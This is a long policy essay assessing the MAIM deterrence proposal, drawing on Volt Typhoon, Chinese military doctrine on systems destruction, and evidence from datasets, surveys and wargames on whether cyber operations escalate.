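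Volt Typhoon started before ChatGPT appeared, so its original purpose can hardly have been to slow an American race to superintelligence. But the agencies warned that its access could let hackers tamper with the heating and cooling of server rooms. Hendrycks and colleagues give a very similar example, disabling a data centre's cooling, as a way to stop an AI project. China could therefore use access it had acquired for a war to sabotage AI projects without breaking into anything new, and American investigators might see no change until the machines overheated.

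The case also shows that investigators can sometimes infer hackers' purpose. They did so by comparing many victims over a long period, which would be much harder with a single break-in during a crisis. They also only had to determine whether the hackers meant to spy or to disrupt, which is easier than determining whether they meant to disrupt an AI project or a military deployment. Investigators could not infer the intended target of a disruption from the hackers' quiet behaviour or long stay.

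### Access that nobody can find

American efforts to remove the hackers have had limited success. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, found that Volt Typhoon continued to attack utilities through 2025. Its chief executive, Rob Lee, told The Record that "we will never find" some of the compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries. Large electricity companies can search for the hackers themselves, but Lee does not expect that many water utilities will ever be able to. Dragos also identified a second group that breaks into utilities and hands its access to Volt Typhoon.

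*China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October 2026 on research tracing a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. Sources said the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* (Paganini, 2026) describes another network, linked to Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups, that survived an American takedown in early 2024. It consists of more than 1,500 hijacked home and office devices, which its operators use to look for openings, especially in US military networks.

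Private contractors make motives even harder to identify. In August 2026, American agencies, including the military's Cyber National Mission Force, accused a Nanjing company of running a hacking group called QTFY. The company does business with units of China's civilian intelligence ministry, but some of its hackers used to serve in the PLA. The hackers have also bought and sold access to victims' networks, so one customer could buy access for spying and another could later use it for sabotage.

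*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and CNMF, 2026) lists targets that could support several theories about the group's motives. The group attacked three Energy Department laboratories, scanned power companies and tried and failed to break into a semiconductor company, which might suggest an interest in AI. It stole data from defence contractors and installed malware in Taiwan's energy sector, which might suggest preparation for war. It also probed a children's hospital, which fits neither theory. The simplest explanation may be that the group, a contractor, attacks any target it can profit from.

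### The reported warning in Geneva

In December 2024, Chinese and American officials discussed the hacking at a secret meeting in Geneva. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* summarizes a Wall Street Journal account, based on unnamed sources, in which the Chinese side linked the attacks to American support for Taiwan. The Americans concluded that Beijing wanted to scare the United States out of intervening in a conflict over the island.

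The article's title overstates what happened. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), is more accurate and quotes the Journal's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation interpreted the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan, but China did not explicitly confess.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the account complete disinformation in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025). The spokesman complained about American cyberattacks on Chinese infrastructure and about American military cooperation with Taiwan in cyberspace, and urged Washington to "avoid miscalculation". On another occasion, the ministry said that Volt Typhoon was an international ransomware group and that American agencies had planted Chinese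 text in malware to frame China.

If the American interpretation is right, Volt Typhoon was meant to deter as well as to prepare for war, and it could only deter if Washington knew about it. A side effect of such a warning is that American officials who believe China hacks utilities because of Taiwan will probably assume the same about the next break-in they find. This matters for MAIM because a Chinese agency that entered a power company solely to watch or disrupt a nearby AI project would have great difficulty convincing them that the break-in was not about Taiwan.

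### The July 2026 breach in Taiwan

Taiwan's energy companies supply both the chip fabs and the armed forces, so hackers in the companies' networks could be preparing to disrupt either. In July 2026, Taiwanese monitors detected an attack on government agencies that combined human hackers with AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a series of tasks largely on their own. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the digital ministry began issuing alerts on 20 July and disclosed the attack on 13 August.

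The Israeli company Dream recovered the agents' working files, which showed that over four days a team of agents had extracted officials' passwords, stolen personnel records from the justice ministry and looked for weaknesses at the nuclear safety agency. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the attackers compromised at least 85 accounts, took more than 2,500 personnel records and extended the operation to at least seven energy companies. *Inside the AI Hack That Hunted Taiwan’s Energy Vulnerabilities* (Webster and Wiley, 2026) describes the energy systems as a primary target.

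Taiwan's government did not name a culprit, and Dream did not attribute the attack to a particular group. But Dream's researchers found internal messages in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, which suggested a link to China. The hackers' interest in energy also fits an older pattern. According to The Washington Times (2026), Taiwan's security bureau found that Chinese hackers intensively probed energy companies' control systems and planted malware in 2025. The bureau says that some of that year's cyberattacks coincided with Chinese military drills.

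Blockade planners would want to know how Taiwan's power system might fail. So would anyone planning to stop the fabs without firing a missile, and an ordinary spy might too. As AI agents make break-ins easier, a government can look for weaknesses in many more places, including some it has no particular plan to attack. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted by Blanchard and Satter, cautions that a capable person still chose the targets and gave the agents their objective. Even if defenders recover the agents' files, as Dream did, they may not learn why that person wanted the information.

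### Chinese accusations against the United States

China says it is the target of similar preparations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps Beijing Time. The centre serves communications, finance, power, transport and defence, which depend on accurate time. The ministry says the NSA stole data from employees' phones from March 2022, entered the centre's computers from April 2023, and then used 42 hacking tools to try to reach a ground-based timing system (Cui, 2025, *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*). The ministry also accuses the United States of launching cyberattacks from technical bases in Taiwan.

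The ministry's post claimed to have evidence but did not provide it, as the Associated Press' *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) reports. China's computer emergency response team did publish a technical analysis. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* notes that neither China's allies nor private security companies have backed the accusation, whereas agencies from more than a dozen allied countries had supported the American-led advisory that August. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the operation, so the public has no good basis for deciding whether it happened.

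The accusation shows how hard it is to judge a hacker's purpose, even if the hacking was real. The ministry accused the NSA of stealing state secrets and of preparing to "disable and sabotage" the timing system. American spies could have wanted only to learn how a military backup to satellite navigation worked. Chinese officials chose the more alarming interpretation, much as American officials did with Volt Typhoon, though the Americans had evidence from many more victims.

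Beijing still cites the case. In August 2026, after Washington publicized QTFY, a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused the United States of preparing for possible "large-scale destructive operations", according to *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026). A mainland statement translated by Taiwan Security Monitor also puts the number of cyberattacks from Taiwan in 2025 at nearly 4,000, including some on energy and transport.

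American plans give Beijing further reason for suspicion. In early 2026 the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about tools that would automatically explore China's power grids and other networks for use in a future conflict, according to OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*. OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations* (2026) reports that China promised to protect itself in response. If an American AI company helps find targets in the Chinese grid, Beijing has a military reason to hack that company as well as one connected with superintelligence. The company's security staff could not easily tell which reason motivated a break-in.

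### The cybersecurity dilemma

In a security dilemma, weapons that one state buys for protection frighten its neighbours, who arm themselves in turn. The political scientist Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) that hacking produces a particularly difficult version. A government that wants to know what attacks are coming has a good defensive reason to enter its rival's networks. If the rival discovers the intruders, it sees that they already have much of the access they would need for an attack. It will probably assume they are preparing one and hack back, for reasons it also regards as defensive.

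The need to prepare in advance makes this worse. A state can't count on gaining access after a crisis begins, so even a government that hopes never to attack may want to break in early. Its rival may then find the intruders when there is no crisis to explain their presence.

*The Cyber Gap* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, finds that American offensive operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without seriously reducing China's capacity. It still recommends more such operations against Chinese hackers and the infrastructure that supports them, which would probably intensify the dilemma. Washington would see the operations as defence, but Chinese officials who found Americans inside a network that the hackers shared with other users might see preparation for an attack.

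The dilemma applies to states whose intentions are less hostile than they appear, so it is not an excuse for every intrusion. According to the United States, Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt civilian services, and Ferren and colleagues think China wants leverage in peacetime as well as an advantage in war. Better communication would not remove a threat that Beijing intended to make, but it might help Washington distinguish preparation, which can continue for years, from a decision to attack.

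### What more cyber options would add

To improve their cyber weapons, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, states would have to break into more networks in peacetime. How much ambiguity this added would depend on which networks they entered.

A foreign government might hack an AI company's training systems to steal a model, spoil its training or learn about military contracts, but that access would be of relatively little use in delaying warships. Access to a power or water company would be much more useful for that. Hendrycks and colleagues include attacks on nearby power plants among their examples of overt sabotage, so their proposal covers both kinds of target.

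Better security at AI companies could push saboteurs towards more dangerous targets. If hackers could no longer enter a company's systems, they might try the local water utility, which Lee thinks may never be able to detect them. This gives some unexpected support to Hendrycks's view that AI companies should remain vulnerable to a superpower.

Suppose China had 40 hidden points of access to American utilities for use in a war and added ten solely to stop AI projects. If investigators found one in five, they would find ten instead of eight, and would probably treat all ten as preparation for war. The extra two might make little difference in an ordinary year, but they could matter if investigators found them the week Chinese ships surrounded Taiwan.

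American access to Chinese utilities would be at least as ambiguous. Two state-owned companies run most of China's power grid, which supplies both data centres and military bases. If American hackers entered one of these companies' networks to reach an AI project, they would also gain access that American commanders might want in a war. Even if the United States sincerely assured China that the operation concerned only AI, those commanders could still use the access later.

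Defenders of MAIM can reply that each country already assumes the other has hacked its networks, so a few more break-ins would change little. That is plausible in peacetime, when governments have mostly responded to such discoveries with accusations and arrests rather than force.

### Whether declared limits would help

Governments could declare some networks off limits. In a narrow version, each would promise not to sabotage AI projects through power, water or telecoms companies that also served the public. This fits Hendrycks's preference for sparing power plants that supply cities. But if both militaries kept their access to the same companies for a possible war, defenders who found an intruder would still not know whether it was there for that war or to sabotage an AI project.

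A useful limit would have to ban intrusions into a network whatever their purpose. If both governments promised to stay out of civilian water systems, defenders who found one of them there would know that it had broken the promise. They could not prove that a system was free of hackers, but they would learn more from each discovery than they do now. Finding an intrusion would also be more alarming, so the two governments would need a way to report an old or unauthorized one before either treated it as a deliberate breach.

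Existing rules don't go that far. UN members have agreed on a non-binding norm against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure in breach of international law, but hidden access need not damage anything until someone uses it. Networks with military uses are harder to put off limits, and The Record notes that spying on a service like China's timing system would not necessarily violate the UN norms. China would also have to control contractors like QTFY and the people who buy access from them, while publicly denying that it does such hacking.

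Taiwan is the greatest obstacle. If Beijing values access to American utilities as a way to discourage intervention, it would have to give up part of its strategy for the island to make AI sabotage less ambiguous. Washington would have to give up access that its commanders might want if deterrence failed. Neither government is likely to accept these concessions as a minor technical addition to an agreement on AI.

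Physical separation would require less trust. If a data centre had its own power supply and communications lines, a saboteur could attack them without hitting systems that also serve a naval base, and the attack would be easier to interpret. But an independent power supply would also keep the data centre running when the grid failed, so a rival might see it as the kind of hardening that states are supposed to avoid under MAIM.

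## Chinese military doctrine and AI infrastructure

A data centre with its own power supply could still be a military target if American forces relied on its computers. MAIM assumes that a state can attack a rival's AI project separately from the rival's armed forces. PLA theorists, by contrast, describe the enemy's forces as one connected system and judge each target by what it contributes to the whole. The PLA would therefore probably treat an AI data centre as part of that system and decide whether to attack it as it would with a radar station or a fuel depot.

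### The enemy as a system of systems

The PLA developed this idea by watching American victories. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom 2018), a RAND study of Chinese military textbooks, journals and newspapers, traces it to the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo War. Yugoslavia's forces survived the Kosovo War relatively intact, but Yugoslavia still lost after the American-led coalition paralysed the system they relied on to fight. PLA theorists concluded that a country could win a modern war without annihilating the enemy's army.

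Chinese military doctrine seeks to win through systems destruction warfare. Each side fights with an operational system with five main parts: command, firepower, reconnaissance and intelligence, support, and "information confrontation", which covers attacking and defending information systems. Information networks connect the parts so that they achieve more together than they would separately, which Chinese texts express as 1 + 1 > 2. If an attacker damages one part badly enough, the others suffer too, and together they achieve less than they would separately (1 + 1 < 2).

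Engstrom finds four kinds of target in the PLA literature, in rough order of importance. The first three are the flow of information, the essential elements of the enemy's system, and the system's architecture. If the PLA disrupted the flow of information by disabling important data links and network sites, a missile crew might still have its missiles but no longer know where to aim them. The essential elements include the system's ability to command, find targets and fire. The architecture is the physical nodes of a whole command or surveillance network, and attacking it might take many precise strikes over a wide area.

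The remaining target is the time an enemy takes to complete the cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation that every operational system repeats. If the PLA disabled a weapon just before the order to fire arrived, the enemy would have to notice the loss, choose another weapon and start the cycle again.

*Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm, 2020) describes a strategy in which the PLA would first try to crash the enemy's information networks, by physical attack or other means, and then destroy the isolated forces with long-range weapons. If the first step worked well, much of the second might be unnecessary. The US Army trains its soldiers to expect something similar. In TRADOC's *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), the PLA attacks command systems first, then advanced weapons, then support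 systems, and finally morale.

Systems destruction still seems to be current PLA theory. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), says PLA writings call it "the next way of war", and the US National Defense University teaches it as the PLA's theory of victory. The following year's report, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes a newer "core operational concept", multi-domain precision warfare, in which the PLA would use a network of sensors and command systems, aided by AI, to find weak points in the American system and combine its forces across all domains to exploit them.

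### "Intelligentized" warfare and the forces of 2024

Chinese officers call the next stage of war "intelligentized", meaning that armies would use AI throughout their operations, from analysing intelligence to controlling drones and advising commanders. Dahm regards this as an extension of the PLA's existing strategy, because the main aim is still to control information and paralyse the enemy. AI could make the strategy more practical, since military networks may become too complex for people to analyse during a battle. Some Chinese authors identify decision-making as the slowest step in military action, so an AI system that helps American commanders decide faster would be a natural target for disruption.

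The PLA is still working out the theory and experimenting with the technology. According to a RAND paper on Chinese strategy, the outcome will depend largely on whether the PLA can apply big data and AI to military purposes and combine them with its existing ideas about joint operations.

China has also reorganized the units that would fight for control of information. In April 2024 it dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had been the core of its information warfare since 2016, and put three successors directly under the Central Military Commission, its highest military decision-making body. The new Information Support Force runs the PLA's own networks and communications. The Cyberspace Force handles cyber operations, electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance and psychological operations, while the Aerospace Force supports most of China's satellites. Takshashila Institution's *New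 Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) links the change to Xi's call to coordinate the building and use of network information systems.

In a war over Taiwan, the Cyberspace Force would try to seize "information dominance", which PLA theorists consider a precondition for control of the air or sea, so its attacks would probably come early. None of the missions the Department of War lists for the force is specific to foreign AI projects. A peacetime operation to delay an American AI model might not involve the PLA, because China's civilian intelligence ministry also uses hackers. Military doctrine is a poor guide to that ministry's plans.

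### One data centre with two uses

American forces rent much of their computing from private companies. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, covering work from unclassified to top secret. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI developers, including OpenAI and Google. Companies often keep classified work on separate computers, so China could not assume that a particular data centre served the armed forces. It would also have trouble ruling this out.

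Suppose an American headquarters uses an AI model to compare surveillance reports and recommend where to send ships near Taiwan. The model runs in a data centre where the owner is also training a much more capable successor. Someone thinking in terms of MAIM would see the data centre as the site of a frontier AI project, while a PLA planner would see it as part of the American reconnaissance system, because the model interprets the reports, and part of the command system, because it recommends the moves. Engstrom's account of Chinese terms allows for both views. PLA authors distinguish a single system (*xitong*) from a system of systems (*tixi*), but the boundary depends on perspective, since a computer is made of parts and is also part of a larger network.

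The PLA would not automatically prioritise the data centre. Its planners are supposed to assess how much each target affects the enemy's whole system and to look for bottlenecks. If the headquarters could switch to another data centre within minutes, disabling this one would achieve little. The connection between the model and the headquarters might matter more, and cutting it for an hour at the right time might be enough. Sabotaging the new model's training would not help the PLA in the battle, because nobody is using that model to fight yet.

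A government following MAIM, by contrast, would want to set the training back by months and would gain nothing from cutting the headquarters' connection. Investigators might eventually infer the attacker's purpose from what the attack disrupted. But an attack that shut down the whole site would serve both purposes, and during a Taiwan crisis American officials would have good reason to assume the purpose was military.

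Chinese officials would face the same problem if the sabotaged data centre were in China. China's military-civil fusion policy encourages civilian and military organizations to share technology and resources, and the Department of War reports that companies and universities continuously support the PLA's AI projects. PLA officers are taught to begin a war by disabling the enemy's information networks, so they might interpret the loss of a large computing site as the first step of an American attack and expect missile strikes to follow.

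A data centre's military importance could also change quickly. The PLA assembles a complete operational system for a particular conflict rather than keeping one in peacetime, and it takes account of the enemy system it expects to face. Chinese planners might ignore a commercial site for years, then include it in their assessment of the enemy system because an American command had started using it during a crisis. The company's AI project would then be in more danger, even if the project had not changed and Chinese leaders were no more worried about superintelligence than before.

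### What Chinese texts say about computing power

The idea that the PLA would attack AI data centres is mostly an inference. Engstrom describes four kinds of target and does not name data centres among them. The "vital information network sites" in the first category could include them, but PLA literature gives few details about the enemy's essential elements. Engstrom suggests that the subject may be too sensitive to publish, or that PLA authors expect every enemy's system to be different.

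*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, from the American defence research centre CNA, finds that Chinese writers emphasize an army's need for data, algorithms and computing power. This emphasis alone doesn't show that the PLA would attack an enemy's computing power, but the inference is fairly short because PLA theory calls for attacking what the enemy's system depends on.

The Department of War infers that China's first targets for cyberattacks would include military logistics, the networks that American forces use for command and surveillance, and civilian targets of political and economic significance. The aim would be to deter the United States from intervening and to weaken public support for the war. The department does not list data centres, but a well-known AI company could qualify as a target of economic significance. China might attack it to frighten the American public, whether or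 not the armed forces used its models.

One article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, comes closer to the fears behind MAIM. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) argue that AGI would favour the attacker so strongly that the best defence would be to strike first, which would increase the risk of war. They also urge readers to consider how to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with AGI. Both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. The article appeared in January 2025, two months before the MAIM proposal.

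Rong and Hu discuss what AGI would do on the battlefield and worry about whether people could control it at all. They do not mention data centres or propose sabotaging another country's AI project. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up and reports that PLA discussion moved on to practical matters, such as using DeepSeek's models. The article is good evidence that two senior military academics took AGI seriously, but weak evidence that the PLA has made plans to stop an American project.

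### Why doctrine is not a war plan

The PLA's public writings are an imperfect guide to what it would attack, since officers do not publish their target lists. Engstrom warns that many of the capabilities in PLA writings were aspirational, that authors disagreed even about how many main parts an operational system has, and that the most sensitive ideas might never appear in public. Dahm says that articles in *PLA Daily* have the military establishment's tacit approval but are far from authoritative guidance. The PLA might also be unable to do what its theorists recommend. The Department of War expects it to have some difficulty using cyber capabilities in a Taiwan campaign, because it lacks combat experience and its information forces are probably still adjusting to the 2024 reorganization.

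China's political leaders could also refuse to permit an attack on American data centres. PLA writings on "war control" call for avoiding war where possible, managing the timing, pace and scope of a conflict, and limiting its cost and duration. Governments sometimes attack data centres, as Iran has in the Gulf, but those on American soil would be obvious targets for Beijing to rule out. While Chinese leaders still hoped to keep the United States out of the fighting, they might let the PLA jam communications near Taiwan but forbid attacks on the American mainland.

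It is less certain that this restraint would last. The Department of War finds that the PLA has become more confident about escalation, including against the United States. It also reports that the PLA views a great-power war as a clash of national systems, civilian as well as military, and expects a conflict with the United States to become a "national total war". The phrase means mobilizing the whole country, not pursuing unlimited aims, but such mobilization makes it harder to treat an AI company as separate from the armed forces. Once American forces had joined the fighting, Chinese officers who wanted to attack a commercial cloud service could argue that it was already part of the war.

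### The American equivalent

The United States has a similar tendency, which is unsurprising because the PLA learned much from American campaigns. In 1995 John Warden, a US Air Force colonel, published "The Enemy as a System", an essay that ranked leadership and essential services such as energy as more important targets than armies in the field. Dahm thinks American planners tend to value AI more for firepower and manoeuvre, while Chinese planners want it for disrupting networks. But Dahm also recommends that the United States use AI to attack China's information-centred capabilities.

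Multi-domain precision warfare would give American commanders more reason to attack Chinese data centres, because the PLA would depend on large amounts of computing to coordinate its forces. If some of that computing ran in a commercial data centre, an American attack meant to protect ships near Taiwan could also destroy months of work on a Chinese AI model. Each country could therefore damage the other's AI projects by trying to win the battle, even if neither government had decided to stop the other from building superintelligence.

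## Evidence on whether cyber operations escalate

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to have good cyber weapons so that they can disable an AI project without firing missiles. This would contain a conflict only if the victim did not respond with missiles. RUSI, a British defence research institute, reports that no state has yet answered a cyberattack with conventional force. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) identifies two exceptions, an American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas hackers in 2019, but both targets were non-state groups that could do little in return.

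Whether governments would be as restrained about AI during a Taiwan crisis depends on why they have been restrained so far.

### Twenty years of incidents

The best-known numbers come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and their colleagues have been building since the early 2010s. They search public reports for government cyber operations between pairs of rival states and rate the severity of each from one, for probing a network, to ten, for mass deaths. The second version has 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020 according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, and 429 according to *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023).

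Espionage makes up 61% of the incidents and simple disruption 28%. Only 10.7% are degradation attacks, the most serious type. The researchers rated 115 incidents at level four, a few at five or six, and none higher. Borghard and Lonergan cite an earlier analysis covering 2000 to 2014, in which rivals mostly responded to minor incidents, usually with actions of about the same severity.

A Cato Institute paper on the years to 2016 concludes that cyberattacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. This is reassuring about escalation, but it weakens the case for using cyber threats to change a rival's behaviour. Victims made concessions in only 2.8% of the incidents in the second version of the dataset, or about 12 cases. A saboteur can delay an AI project without a concession from its owner, but should not expect the owner to give up after one attack.

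If none of the 433 incidents caused a war, the risk per incident is probably below about 0.7%, at the 95% confidence level. But most of the incidents were spying. Only about 46 were degradation attacks, the type most like disabling a data centre, and even if none of those caused a war, the risk per attack could be as high as 6%. The data include no attacks above level six, so they provide no upper limit on the risk from those.

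The incidents behind these figures are also not a fair sample. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, the political scientist Jon Lindsay criticized an earlier version of the data for covering only pairs of rivals, and noted that it showed restraint only in publicly reported incidents. The missing secret operations may not matter much, because a cyberattack that started a war would be hard to hide. The bigger problem is that governments have mostly carried out the attacks they expected to get away with, so the record provides little evidence about those they avoided because they feared the response.

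Albania had one of the sharper responses to a cyberattack. After Iran attacked it in 2022 for hosting an Iranian opposition group, Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

### What people say they would support

Surveys let researchers ask about attacks that have not happened. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing in Good Authority, describe an experiment with almost 1,100 Americans. Each participant read about an attack on critical US infrastructure, and the researchers varied both the method (cyberattack, airstrike or nuclear weapon) and the damage. When the attack killed thousands of people, support for retaliating with airstrikes depended on the method:

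| Method of attack | Support for airstrikes in reply |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42% |
| Conventional attack | 55% |
| Nuclear attack | 62% |

Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may find an attack without bombs less frightening. If people do struggle to imagine such a cyberattack, the difference could disappear after a real one. Even so, 42% is a lot of support for bombing another country. Sabotage of an AI project would normally kill nobody, which should reduce public support for airstrikes, but the participants were not told that the attacker was also threatening Taiwan.

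*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans support retaliation in kind. After an attack on an American AI project, that could mean sabotaging a Chinese one. The dispute might then stay limited to AI projects, but each side would have a new grievance.

Covert sabotage may provoke a response more often than the saboteurs hope. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy how the United States should respond to an attack on its forces in Somalia. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or a group with no named sponsor. Casualties were the same in every version. Cadets were more likely to choose escalation after the more deniable attacks, but they chose milder responses.

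This result may come partly from how Sukin and Hedgecock defined escalation, as a move from cyber to armed force or from a proxy to its sponsor. A cadet responding to an armed attack by the Iranian army therefore could not escalate on either measure. The finding that deniable attacks draw milder responses does not have this problem. It applies fairly well to covert AI sabotage, though Sukin and Hedgecock chose Iran partly because it has no nuclear weapons and American escalation against it is plausible.

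The cadets were also quick to suspect a government. Of the 245 who read about the group with no named sponsor, 58% thought a state was behind it, and 29 cadets named China, although nothing in the story suggested Chinese involvement.

### What players do in wargames

Wargames add discussion and time pressure, and the players are sometimes real officials. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer leaders an "offramp", a way to respond without military force. Fischerkeller, in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, disagrees, citing six games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 with 150 to 200 American experts and senior leaders. In five of the games, players launched cyberattacks only after they had begun conventional ones, and some feared that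 cyberattacks could lead to nuclear war.

The players' caution helps to explain why states have rarely carried out severe cyberattacks, but it also means that many American officials thought such attacks dangerous in a crisis. If Chinese leaders think the same, they might hesitate to sabotage an AI project while ships are mobilizing, and they might take American sabotage as a sign that Washington has already accepted the risk of war.

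A speaker in the Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) points out that there is much less evidence about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons than about cyberattacks alone. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tried to fill this gap with a game that 580 people played in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over the region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

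Schneider and colleagues randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably temporarily stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. They told some teams that the neighbour had the same weapon to use against them.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| It had an exploit and no vulnerability | 41% | 21% |
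| It had both | 38% | 11% |
| It had only a vulnerability | 28% | 0% |
| It had neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability struck first, although many analysts had expected vulnerable teams to do so before they lost control of their weapons. Many players on these teams said the vulnerability made them more cautious. Confidence in the exploit was the greater danger. Among the teams with an exploit and no vulnerability, 45% used it in the first scenario and 82% in the second. The exploit was so attractive that over 30% of the teams without one still included it in their plans for the second scenario. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable the enemy's nuclear forces, 39 included the exploit, and 19 of those combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes.

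Some vulnerable teams also added to the risk of escalation by giving junior commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the decision, so that a cyberattack could not stop them from retaliating. One team told its commanders to launch if anyone successfully attacked the command system.

The results apply directly to sabotage of AI data centres only if it reaches, or seems to reach, a nuclear command system. But they suggest that a government able to switch off its rival's military AI might be more tempted to fight, because it might see a brief chance to attack or defend Taiwan while the enemy's forces were confused.

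Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the game's exploit unrealistically powerful. Each group had fewer than 30 teams on average, so the nuclear figures are based on a handful of decisions. Nobody played the neighbour, so the game shows how teams planned to act but not how two governments would react to each other.

A newer game, described in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding et al., 2025), comes closest to a Taiwan crisis. Senior experts from government, industry and research played US cabinet members. In the scenario, China quarantined Taiwan and disrupted American military communications. As the United States mobilized, a cyberattack on a Chicago water plant poisoned thousands of people, killing some. American intelligence had low confidence about who was responsible, but judged that China wanted to distract Washington from an invasion.

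The confrontation over Taiwan seems to have reduced the players' doubts about who was responsible. The player acting as chief of staff called the poisoning "an act of war, especially taken in conjunction with what's happening in Taiwan". Most players in this game and two parallel games about Russia and Iran said that the attacker's intent did not matter. That is bad for MAIM, which relies on the victim understanding that an attack concerns only AI.

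Even so, the players in the China game were cautious about using force. Some wanted to hit back only in cyberspace, and others worried that an attack on infrastructure in mainland China would bring immediate military conflict. They used the word "kinetic" six times, compared with 20 times in the Iran game, where a cyberattack had killed thousands and the culprit was clear. Because the three scenarios differed in several ways, it is impossible to tell how much of the players' caution came from China's strength, the lower death toll or the doubts about who was responsible.

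### Why cyber conflict has stayed limited

Borghard and Lonergan argue that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. A government that wants to retaliate with a cyber operation needs access to a suitable target, and may not have it when the crisis comes. An official playing a cyber role in the Russia game said that preparing a response would probably take weeks. Such delays give leaders time to calm down and talk. They could also lead to escalation, because a government that must respond immediately and has no cyber weapon ready may choose another kind of response.

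The damage is also usually modest and temporary. In 2015, hackers whom investigators linked to Russia cut off power to 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours, with no reported casualties. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy cut off power to more than 8.5 million Americans, some for weeks, and the outages led to about 50 deaths. Borghard and Lonergan use this comparison to argue that even a severe attack on a power grid would kill fewer people than a limited military operation. The costliest cyberattack they discuss, the 2017 NotPetya malware, did an estimated $10 billion of damage, but no government treated it as an act of war.

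Secrecy also helps limit escalation. Victims need time to work out who attacked them, and may not want to reveal how they know. Attackers have a reason to wait, because using a cyber weapon usually exposes it and lets the victim repair the weakness. They may also lose a valuable source of intelligence. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months.

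The book *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* (Lonergan and Lonergan, 2023) argues that cyber operations have not led to increasingly severe violence, but it also describes a narrow set of conditions in which they might. Conventional and nuclear forces both depend on computer networks, so a cyber operation could threaten a nuclear command system even if the attacker was after something else.

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* explains how cyber operations might escalate unintentionally. A nuclear-armed state could mistake spying on its command network for an attack, or malware could accidentally spread to that network from systems that support conventional forces.

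 spying on its command network for an attack on it, or malware could spread there by accident from systems that support ordinary forces.

### Whether AI sabotage would be different

Fischerkeller points out that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. Most of the record comes from ordinary times, when leaders are less hurried and less afraid of war. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the situation and can change quickly. In relatively peaceful periods, cyber operations relieve pressure by giving leaders a nonlethal way to act. In an acute crisis, they may speed up the move to war, which Healey and Jervis call "escalation inversion".

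Cyberattacks have stayed limited largely because they did little harm, but MAIM depends on sabotage harmful enough to make a bid for dominance pointless. American leaders might tolerate a ruined training run more easily than NotPetya if they counted only lives and money, but they would not judge it that way if they believed the run would decide whether their country survived the century. MAIM should deter better as both governments take superintelligence more seriously, but the record of past cyberattacks would then be less reassuring.

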